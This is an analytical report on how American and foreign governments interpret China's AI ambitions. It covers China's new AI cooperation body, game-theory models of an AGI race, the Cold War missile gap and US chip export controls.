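American analysts have few chances to ask Chinese decision-makers what they want. The commission sent a delegation to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026, its first trip to China in seven years. *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and businesses, as well as US diplomats. According to Guancha, Kuiken complained that the delegation had failed to arrange many of the meetings it wanted.

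Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese technology, offered an explanation in the same article. He said Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policymaking rather than a neutral fact-finder, because its reports often call for closer scrutiny of Chinese technology. In his view, letting the heads of leading companies speak frankly to commissioners would be risky for Beijing and bring it little benefit.

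Hawkish reports reduce access, so analysts have to rely more on published plans, company announcements and leaks, which can lead to more hawkish reports. More meetings would help only up to a point, because Chinese officials have reasons to reassure American visitors. The commission plans to return every year, which would at least let its members compare answers over time.

### Companies that invoke China

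American companies also influence how Washington reads China, and they often cite China to argue for opposite policies. In November 2024, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap". Lovely compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles.

By late 2026 the main argument was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Rhodium describes two camps. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing power before this becomes possible. They also argue that America can slow its own development for safety only if controls slow China too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November, was in the other camp, treating self-improvement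 as a normal step in AI development and arguing that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance.

Anthropic and Nvidia each benefit from the policy they support. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and exports bring Nvidia revenue. A commercial motive doesn't make a company wrong, so both arguments need to be tested against evidence.

Rhodium's forecasts allow part of such a test. They estimate how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use, including what those firms rent from abroad.

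| US policy | If China fails to expand chip production quickly | If China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting American computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls, well enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls increase the American lead in either column. But if Huang was right that the controls caused China to succeed, the choice would be between the top left and bottom right cells of the table, which both show a fivefold lead. Strict controls would then not have increased the lead by 2030, although they would have widened it in the years before.

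Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's case for selling chips to China depends partly on China's priorities. It is strongest if China would keep buying American chips whenever Washington allowed it. But Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 suggest that it wants self-reliance whatever Washington does. If so, selling more chips would do less to keep China dependent on them than Huang hoped.

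### Incentives in Congress

Members of Congress have more reason to overstate a Chinese threat than to understate it, because few voters will blame them for warning of a race that never happens, while opponents will use it against them if they dismiss one that turns out to be real. A committee set up to investigate China will also tend to attribute things with several causes, such as the low price of an AI model, to Chinese motives.

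Alarming claims also spread easily. Lovely points out that Helberg's remark about China racing towards AGI went unchallenged in a Reuters story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the commission's report. Anyone who read only the story would not know how little evidence the report contained for the claim.

Congress hears differing opinions on China, though lawmakers can choose which testimony to repeat. At a House hearing in June 2026, some witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

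### Translation choices

The commission's handling of the ambiguous Chinese term for general AI shows how much a translator can decide. In 2024 the commission used "AGI" for what it wanted the United States to build. In *Two Loops*, Luong kept that definition of "AGI" but used "general AI" for what China was pursuing, which she defined as broadly capable AI with a focus on goals such as more productive factories.

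Luong's choice avoids treating every Chinese reference to general AI as a plan to match the human mind, but it may overcorrect. She supports it with a CSET study from July 2022, months before ChatGPT, and her paper came out shortly after China adopted a five-year plan that probably uses the term to mean AGI. A congressional staff member who relied on her glossary could miss that change. But always translating the term as "AGI" would make documents about ordinary industrial software look like evidence of an AGI race.

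## How do governments outside the US read China's priorities?

European and Asian governments have said much less than the US government about a Chinese race to AGI. EU officials worry more about industry and dependence, while Japanese and Taiwanese officials worry more about war. India competes with China and avoids close ties with it. Dozens of developing countries want the training, models and computing power that China might provide.

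### The European Union

The EU's basic position on China dates from 2019, when the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief called China a partner on some subjects, an economic competitor for technological leadership, and a "systemic rival" with a different model of government. This position predates ChatGPT and concerns industry and influence, not AGI.

Later policies made the concerns more specific. In its 2022 strategy on technical standards, the European Commission complained that other countries were pursuing international standards more assertively than the EU. Standards matter commercially because companies whose products already meet them avoid the cost of redesign. In October 2023, the Commission named AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology as the four technologies whose security risks it wanted to assess first. It was worried about military use and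 human rights abuses. The list applies to every foreign country, but China is an obvious concern.

The EU's programme resembles AI+ in some ways. In April 2025 the Commission announced plans for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and in October it published a strategy to get more companies and public bodies to use AI. The Commission wants Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers, which for AI often means American ones. Cheap Chinese open-weight models could help the EU rely less on the United States, but they could also be a security risk.

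### The United Kingdom

British governments have treated China as a security threat that they also need to talk to. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Two weeks later, Chinese officials attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

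Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 calls China a "sophisticated and persistent challenge" and emphasises its military and technological power. Investment screening is the main protection for British AI companies. Since January 2022, anyone buying more than a quarter of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, has had to notify the government first. Ministers did not have to decide whether China was seeking AGI in order to adopt this rule or to invite China to the Bletchley summit.

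### Japan and Taiwan

Japan's Defence Ministry published its annual white paper on 4 August 2026. The ministry describes China's military activities as the greatest strategic challenge Japan has ever faced, according to News On Japan's *Japan Defense White Paper Highlights AI and Drone Warfare*. *Japan’s 2026 defense white paper highlights ‘new era of crisis’ in Indo-Pacific* (Arthur, 2026) reports that the ministry also pointed to China's growing cooperation with Russia.

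A new section of the white paper covers AI and drones, but its lessons come mainly from Ukraine. Armies there have launched coordinated attacks with missiles and large numbers of cheap drones, and AI has sped up military decisions. The ministry concludes that Japan must build up equipment and ammunition in peacetime for a war that could be long. It is concerned about the military advantage that existing AI can already provide.

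Xinhua's *Japan's new defense white paper seen as laying groundwork for military expansion* (2026) gives a hostile account of Japan's plans to revise its three main security documents by the end of the year, develop more long-range missiles and make more use of private companies' technology for national security. The last plan has something in common with China's civil-military fusion, though Xinhua doesn't make the comparison.

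Taiwan faces the most direct threat. In early 2025 it banned government agencies from using DeepSeek. In its October 2025 defence report, the Defence Ministry warned that China was using AI to look for weak points in critical infrastructure and to spread disinformation. The following month the National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, reported that five popular Chinese AI apps collected too much data and repeated Beijing's political positions. Taiwanese officials therefore see China as seeking both military advantage and influence.

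Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, which China needs. Since June 2025, Taiwanese companies have needed a licence to export to Huawei or the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. When Graylin and colleagues visited Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese contacts asked for access to TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, among other things. They considered this easier to get than the machines for making the most advanced chips, and thought China could not produce usable machines of this kind for about five years.

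### India

India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps on security grounds in 2020, after a deadly clash on its border with China. But its AI policy shares some of China's aims. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.25 billion that subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers and supports Indian models and datasets. India's usual approach is to build a shared public service, such as its digital identity and payment systems, and let private companies develop products on top. Officials have done the same in AI with Bhashini, a public service that translates between Indian languages.

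India did not join China's new AI organisation in July 2026, as Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports. An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests security concerns and India's geopolitical alignments as possible reasons, but this is the columnist's guess. India had chosen a minister to lead its delegation to United Nations talks on AI in Geneva ten days earlier, according to IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026), so it was evidently willing to discuss AI with China in a forum that China did not host.

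The table summarises what officials in each place emphasise. The second column is partly an inference from their policies, especially for India.

| Government | What it mainly takes China to be seeking | What it fears or wants | Main policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Industrial leadership and influence over rules | Dependence, lost markets, weaker say over standards | Risk assessments, European computing power, wider adoption |
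| United Kingdom | Technological and military power | Espionage, but also cooperation on AI safety | Investment screening and diplomacy |
| Japan | Military advantage | A long war involving drones and AI | Missiles, unmanned systems, larger stockpiles |
| Taiwan | Military advantage and political influence | Attack, disinformation, loss of its lead in chips | Bans on Chinese AI in government, export licences |
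| India | Economic and political influence | Security risks and dependence | App bans, public computing power, Indian models |

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Many poorer countries see more of an opportunity in Chinese AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. The signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

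Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Xinhua reported that there were 38 founding members by November. No major Western democracy was among the original 29. China had invited many more countries than signed. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the AI conference that opened the next day.

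Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains the WAICO agreement article by article (Magliveras, 2026). WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help members train people and coordinate their rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. None of these functions guarantees a member any particular amount of money or computing power.

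WAICO's members pay annual dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. Governments, companies and individuals can also contribute with the approval of WAICO's Council, where members make decisions. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the organisation that advises other countries on AI, although contributions must not distort WAICO's aims.

WAICO's Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of all members must attend, and a proposal needs two thirds of those present and voting. With 38 full members, at least 26 must attend. If exactly 26 voted, China and 17 others, fewer than half of the members, could set WAICO's policy.

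WAICO needs three ratifications before it formally exists. China's legislature was the first to ratify, on 6 November, according to the *Beijing Daily*. Magliveras points out that the low threshold lets WAICO start quickly but could leave it with very few working members if the other signatories are slow to ratify.

### What China is offering

Most of the specific promises came from Xi Jinping at the Shanghai conference and were for developing countries in general. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi offered 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with six regional or political groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

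The training offer is a modest 1,000 places a year, so even if only WAICO's members received them, each would get fewer than 30. MAZU may be worth more to a country with frequent floods and few forecasters. India belongs to two of the six groups, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, so it might benefit from the centres without joining WAICO.

Several governments said openly what they wanted. An AI-generated summary from Caixin Global (2026) reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's Central Asia office. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted AI to help fight online scams and human trafficking. Cameroon's telecoms minister said that global rules must not marginalise developing countries, according to Fudan University.

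Ethiopia's technology ministry presented WAICO membership as a sign of its own commitment to AI and digital services, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). These leaders treated China mainly as a supplier and partner. Their remarks are good evidence of what they hope to get, but little evidence of whether they trust China's motives.

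China may find some of these requests difficult to meet. Its developers are short of chips, so it has little advanced computing power to spare. Its draft export controls could also limit which models Chinese companies may deploy abroad.

### Rival or supplement to the UN?

The United Nations set up its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. It was open to all 193 member states. Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed a global fund to help countries with skills, data and affordable computing power.

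WAICO can be read as a rival to this process, because China proposed the organisation, chose its headquarters and can use it to promote its own standards before the UN agrees on anything. Fortune (2026) reports that observers saw it as a response to the United States. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments published by the Slovak-based institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 says he thinks training officials and bringing governments together could gradually make state control of information seem normal. He also calls Serbia's signature a wake-up call for Europe, though this is his advice and not EU policy.

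The other reading is that WAICO adds to the UN's work. The agreement calls for it to promote convergence with the UN process, and Guterres attended the signing. There is also demand for what WAICO offers. In the more than 1,500 submissions the UN collected for its dialogue, governments put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety, according to Graylin and colleagues. Magliveras notes that the UN's current AI initiatives can't produce binding law, so WAICO isn't displacing an imminent treaty.

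China has also worked within the UN. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that at the Dialogue's launch, which the United States did not attend, Chinese representatives warned against letting AI governance become a game for a club of rich countries. Veronika Blablová, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, thinks WAICO could give China a standing group of supporters for such positions. China would then be competing for influence inside the UN rather than trying to replace it.

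Graylin thinks the rival reading is right about China's intentions and the supplementary reading is right about WAICO's actual work. This seems fair so far, though WAICO has done very little. Blablová describes it as mostly a grouping of projects China was already running with individual countries. WAICO's first work programme will be better evidence. Training courses that feed into the UN fund would support the supplementary reading, while technical standards that favour Chinese products would support the rival one.

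### Why the readings differ

These governments can all read the same Chinese plans but reach very different conclusions. Each country's relations with China and the United States seem to matter at least as much as the plans. Japan and Taiwan are located near China's armed forces and rely on American military support, and their officials focus on war. The EU has large industries to protect and depends on American technology. For Ethiopia or Cambodia, affording advanced AI is a more immediate problem than who builds it first.

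American policy can make China's offer more attractive. Blablová mentions Washington's rapidly changing rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models, which could make China look like the more predictable supplier. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both its camp and China's. If Washington sends it, some countries might stay out of WAICO because of American pressure, whatever they think of Chinese AI.

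The pattern has exceptions. Vietnam, like India, has a territorial dispute with China, yet it joined WAICO and India did not. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), a study of 327 official policy documents, argues that the usual picture of a race between the United States and China misrepresents what governments are doing about AI.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different ministries. A defence ministry's job is to look for threats, and a technology ministry's is to find investment and expertise. Japan's white paper and Ethiopia's statement would probably have differed even if the two countries had the same relations with China.

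## How do misreadings change a rival's strategy?

Many people who work on AI in the United States argue that the country should slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but they believe it can't unless China does too, and that China won't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports hearing this argument often, including from people who had just told him they were not experts on China. The conclusion that nobody can slow down depends on a forecast of Chinese behaviour. Even if the forecast is wrong, it can change American policy, and China may then respond to the new policy.

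### Four sources of error

Mirror-imaging is the error of assuming that a rival thinks as one's own side does and wants the same things. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit each new AI development into a story about AGI, while China's political leaders don't have that endpoint in mind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American policymakers as projecting their own fears and dreams of AGI onto China. An analyst who considers AGI a fantasy can make the same mistake by assuming that practical Chinese officials agree, and may then pay too little attention when they start to discuss it.

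Officials can also go wrong by planning for the worst case. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is racing or probably will. Suppose a cautious official thinks each is 70 per cent likely and plans as if all four were true. If the assumptions were independent, the chance that all four held would be about 24 per cent. They are probably linked, which would make the true figure higher, but the official would still be treating an uncertain outcome as a fact. This does little harm if the preparations are invisible or plainly defensive, but it is more dangerous if they look to the rival like the start of a race.

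A third source of error is inferring intent from capability. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the AI race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to cancel his predecessor's executive order on AI. But the release gave little evidence of the Chinese government's aims.

Analysts may also treat companies and the state as a single actor. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the debate over a proposed ban on superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage, citing Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's plans to spend more than $53 billion on a path to superintelligence. Alibaba's plans are not necessarily the government's. In July 2026, leaders of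 Chinese AI laboratories told Alvin Graylin that officials had not pressed them to close their models. Graylin and colleagues point out that Reuters and the Financial Times reported that same month that officials were considering limits on exporting the most advanced models.

People who inform a government about a rival may benefit from alarming it. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to the report, one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

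### How a misreading can start a race

A simple game shows when these errors matter. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or pace themselves by developing AI slowly enough to test it properly. The table gives one country's score for each outcome, and the rival's scores follow the same pattern. The numbers are invented.

| | Rival paces itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 1 |
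| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the rival races with probability *p*, a country that paces itself can expect a score of 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*. A country that races can expect 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Pacing is therefore better only if *p* is below one half.

If intelligence analysts put the chance that the rival will race at 40 per cent, pacing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so the government should pace. If they raise their estimate to 60 per cent, pacing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so it should race. The rival may not have changed its plans, but once it sees the other country racing, its own best choice is to race too. Each country then gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both paced, and the analysts seem to have been right even if their report caused the race.

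A country that paces itself because it misses a rival's race gets 1 instead of 2. If it wrongly sees a race and speeds up against a rival that would have paced itself, it gets 3 instead of 4 at first, then 2 if the rival responds. In this game, wrongly seeing a race therefore loses a country at least as much as missing one.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing has an expected score of 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 5 − 3*p*, which is 1 more than pacing for any value of *p*. A government no longer needs to know what its rival intends, because racing is always better. Yet both countries would do better if neither raced than if both did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

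Between these extremes, a larger prize makes a government less tolerant of uncertainty about its rival.

| Score for racing alone | Pacing is better if the chance that the rival races is below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50 per cent |
| 3.5 | 33 per cent |
| 3.9 | 9 per cent |
| 4 or more | Never |

A government that thinks the prize for winning an AI race is equally likely to be 3 or 5 should treat it as 4. At that value, racing is never worse than pacing, and it is better if the rival might race. Two officials can therefore agree completely about China and still disagree about policy, because one thinks the prize is far larger.

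Specialists disagree about which game is closer to reality. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence creates a "trust dilemma", as in the first game, because a race would raise the risks of a war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

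*U* = *m* (own) − *ψm* (rival), where *ψ* is greater than zero.

Anything that slows a country's own progress lowers its score, and the formula has no term for the damage an unsafe system might do to its owner, so both sides cut safety to the minimum. The stated reason for leaving out that damage is that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control is a later one. A government that worried equally about both would need a different formula.

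### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

The prize would be very large if AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the possibility of such an advantage as a hidden premise of the case for racing. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe how its supporters expect it to arise:

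1. AI becomes able to do most or all AI research.
2. Progress speeds up, and the leader's advantage grows because its better AI also does better research.
3. The leader uses this AI to invent and mass-produce weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences and tools for disabling an enemy's computers.
4. It can then disarm its rivals cheaply, or force them to stop their own AI programmes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays were influential in Washington, thought a lead of only months could be decisive if progress became fast enough. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Officials who believe this have reason to race even if they think China probably isn't racing.

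Critics doubt several of these steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the leader would need to be far ahead, and that a rival only slightly behind might still defend itself. Such a rival could steal the leader's models, since AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three out of five. Level five would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. The rival might also sabotage the leader's data centres. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists also find it hard to accept that AI would make their deterrent useless.

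The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a comparison of superintelligence with the atomic bomb, which the United States built first but could not keep as a monopoly. Chinese laboratories seem well placed to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. The comparison supports critics of racing only if rivals have time to follow. Supporters of racing expect the leader's AI to improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. Nobody has observed this, so the dispute depends largely on forecasts.

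Recursive self-improvement might give the leading country a large advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very fast progress would also make it easier to lose control of the AI. A country that can't control its AI doesn't have a decisive advantage, however powerful the AI is.

They model their argument as a modified prisoner's dilemma. They lower the score for a mutual race because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone because they think domination is less likely than its supporters believe. Racing alone and mutual restraint are then both worth 3, a mutual race is worth 1, and restraint while the rival races is worth 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their other claims, that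 racing makes the rival more likely to race and that deterrence or cooperation could stop the rival from racing.

Roussel and colleagues offer a more detailed model. One state is ahead of the other, and neither knows for certain whether superintelligence is possible. Each can pause, which makes its development completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of their arithmetic, a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, so a state that was sure of winning would expect 0.85 × 1 − 0.15*C* from racing. Racing would be worse than getting nothing if the state considered a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win was good.

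The full model has four possible outcomes. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are almost level. At levels of fear in between, both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the first game above. In the fourth outcome, the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. This outcome is the most awkward for people who want the United States to slow down alone, since China is the follower.

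These results depend on what leaders believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause are still limited but improving, because more people are worried about losing control of AI. Some of their evidence comes from researchers' statements and polls of Americans, which reveal little about the views of China's leaders. The warning about human survival that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in November 2026 is more relevant, though it didn't commit the leadership to anything.

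### Seeing a race that isn't there

Fear of a rival can weaken safety rules. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. Opponents warned that it would let China take the lead in AI. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made a similar argument. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind such arguments: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that safety rules greatly slow companies down, and that moving faster makes a country more secure.

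Abiri's best evidence is against dropping safety rules. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a few months gained by skipping tests might soon disappear. Lawfare, a US national security publication, adds that racing ahead can speed up a rival, because other companies copy new methods and train their models on the leader's output. But fast copying also means that a country could lose its lead quickly if it alone slowed down. The evidence against dropping safety rules is therefore stronger than the evidence for a long pause by one country.

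A mistaken fear can also misdirect money. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence technology companies called for more spending to counter China. Some of that money may have been well spent whatever China's aims were, since the Chinese military is buying AI. A crash programme for AGI, such as the one a congressional commission proposed in 2024, is harder to justify if the main reason for it is a Chinese programme that may not exist.

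The most serious risk is that the rival starts to race. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, steps that one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and it responds in kind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the story of a race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. In The Wire China in September 2025, he and Kristy Loke argued that American companies were really racing each other and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification.

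There is some evidence that American rhetoric affects debate inside China. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails to make their case. That is one person's account. Beijing has since put more effort into self-reliance, but it has not visibly responded with a state AGI project. Talk of a race could plausibly cause one, but there is little evidence so far that it has.

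Some of these writers' evidence about China is also getting old. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before the 15th Five-Year Plan mentioned something close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues published in 2026 but cite ChinaTalk's debate from early 2025.

### Missing a real one

A government could also underestimate how seriously Chinese companies take AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that these companies are more serious about AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe. He described them as "fast followers" that expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of safety and security first. If he is right, a Chinese company could reach dangerous capabilities soon after an American one without having done much safety research of its own.

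In the first game, a government that fails to notice a race can still correct its mistake by joining late. If the winner gained a permanent advantage, joining late would not help. This is the best reason to take the possibility of a Chinese race seriously, even if it is fairly unlikely. Governments can prepare without racing by protecting their most capable models from theft, watching for large concentrations of chips, and setting up ways to talk in a crisis. These measures would be useful whether or not China was trying to reach AGI first.

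Preparing only for AGI carries a different risk. A country that judged the quality of China's models correctly but misread its priorities could build the best model and still lose markets to companies that used slightly worse AI more widely. Graylin thinks Washington underestimates China's lead in robot hardware and how much AI is already used in the physical world.

Supporters of racing have several replies to their critics:

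- **A lead buys time for safety.** Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead could spend part of its lead on making AI safe, then negotiate rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in spending a lead this way.
- **Safety research needs powerful AI.** Researchers may have to study advanced models to learn how to control them, and AI could do some of the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but point out that a race leaves less time to study each generation of models. Many of the other dangers also require laws and agreements, which take time.
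- **China may race later anyway.** Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI. If so, an American pause today would waste a temporary lead. The possibility is real, but this argument assumes that American behaviour has little effect on when or whether China wakes up.
- **Faster progress could make the world more stable.** Sarah Kreps makes this case in the same collection as Fearon. Uncertainty about who is ahead can cause wars, so learning sooner what AGI can do might help. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, argues that unrestrained competition invites disaster.

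The first reply is the strongest because some lead probably is useful for safety. But it holds only if leaders are willing to give up part of that lead when safety requires it, even after years of telling the public that falling behind would be catastrophic.

Deterrence is an alternative to both racing and trust. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that each country threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Such threats might slow both sides, but they would make misreadings more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a case in which one country wrongly believes that a data centre is training its rival's most advanced AI and considers firing missiles at it.

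### The missile gap

American politicians misjudged a rival in a similar way around 1960. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, two months later. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. Declassified estimates show that in early 1960, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 of these missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the country, the agencies put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, which was probably still too high.

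American analysts overestimated the Soviet intercontinental missile force partly because they knew the Soviet Union could build such missiles and assumed it would build them as fast as possible, as the United States might have done. Soviet leaders had instead put more effort into shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and were waiting for a better long-range design. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign.

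Kennedy's officials soon realised that the United States was ahead in missiles, but the country still deployed 1,000 Minutemans. In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly described how large the American lead was. A year later Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and over the rest of the decade the Soviet Union built a very large long-range force. The mistaken American fear of being behind was only one cause of this arms race, but it made restraint harder for both sides.

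The comparison with AI is useful but limited. The missile gap was a mistaken estimate of missile numbers, and satellites could correct it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. A satellite photograph of a data centre won't show whether its chips are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

Khrushchev encouraged Americans to overestimate Soviet strength, whereas Chinese leaders have usually played down any race. China's AI capabilities are also unusually easy to test because its companies publish their models, so the main uncertainty today is what the government wants those models to become. It is much harder to infer a government's intentions from its purchases of AI chips, which can serve factories, hospitals and armies, than from its building hundreds of intercontinental missiles, which have almost no civilian use.

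### Chip export controls as a test

US controls on advanced chips show how different readings of China can lead to the same policy. When the controls began in October 2022, US officials said they wanted to cut China off from chips that supported its military modernisation, surveillance and broader economy, according to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025). Fear of AGI also played a part. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of AI turned into a fear that China might reach AGI first and use it to gain an advantage.

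The controls can work as a way of winning a race only if progress depends on large numbers of advanced chips, the United States and its allies can keep those chips from China, and China cannot replace them before the race ends. The value of the controls also depends on what China is trying to do.

| If China mainly wants | What the controls can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before the United States | Slow the training of the largest models | Remove China's reason to race, which they may strengthen |
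| Wide use of AI | Make it more expensive to run large models for millions of users | Stop factories from using small models |
| A stronger military | Make it harder to get the best chips | Stop the military from downloading open-weight models |

The controls have clearly done China some harm. Chinese AI developers told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best international ones. Their engineers also spend time adapting models to Chinese chips instead of improving the models. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund defended the controls by quoting DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said that money had never been the company's problem and that chip bans were.

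China has adapted in several ways. Huawei has tried to compensate for weaker chips by joining up to 8,192 of them into a single system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Graylin considers this expensive but workable for training, though much less effective at lowering the cost of running models. As of August 2026, Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell-class chips, accessed through partners abroad. A US rule in November aimed to close that route. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports widespread chip smuggling, allegedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and argues that more efficient algorithms have made computing power less decisive.

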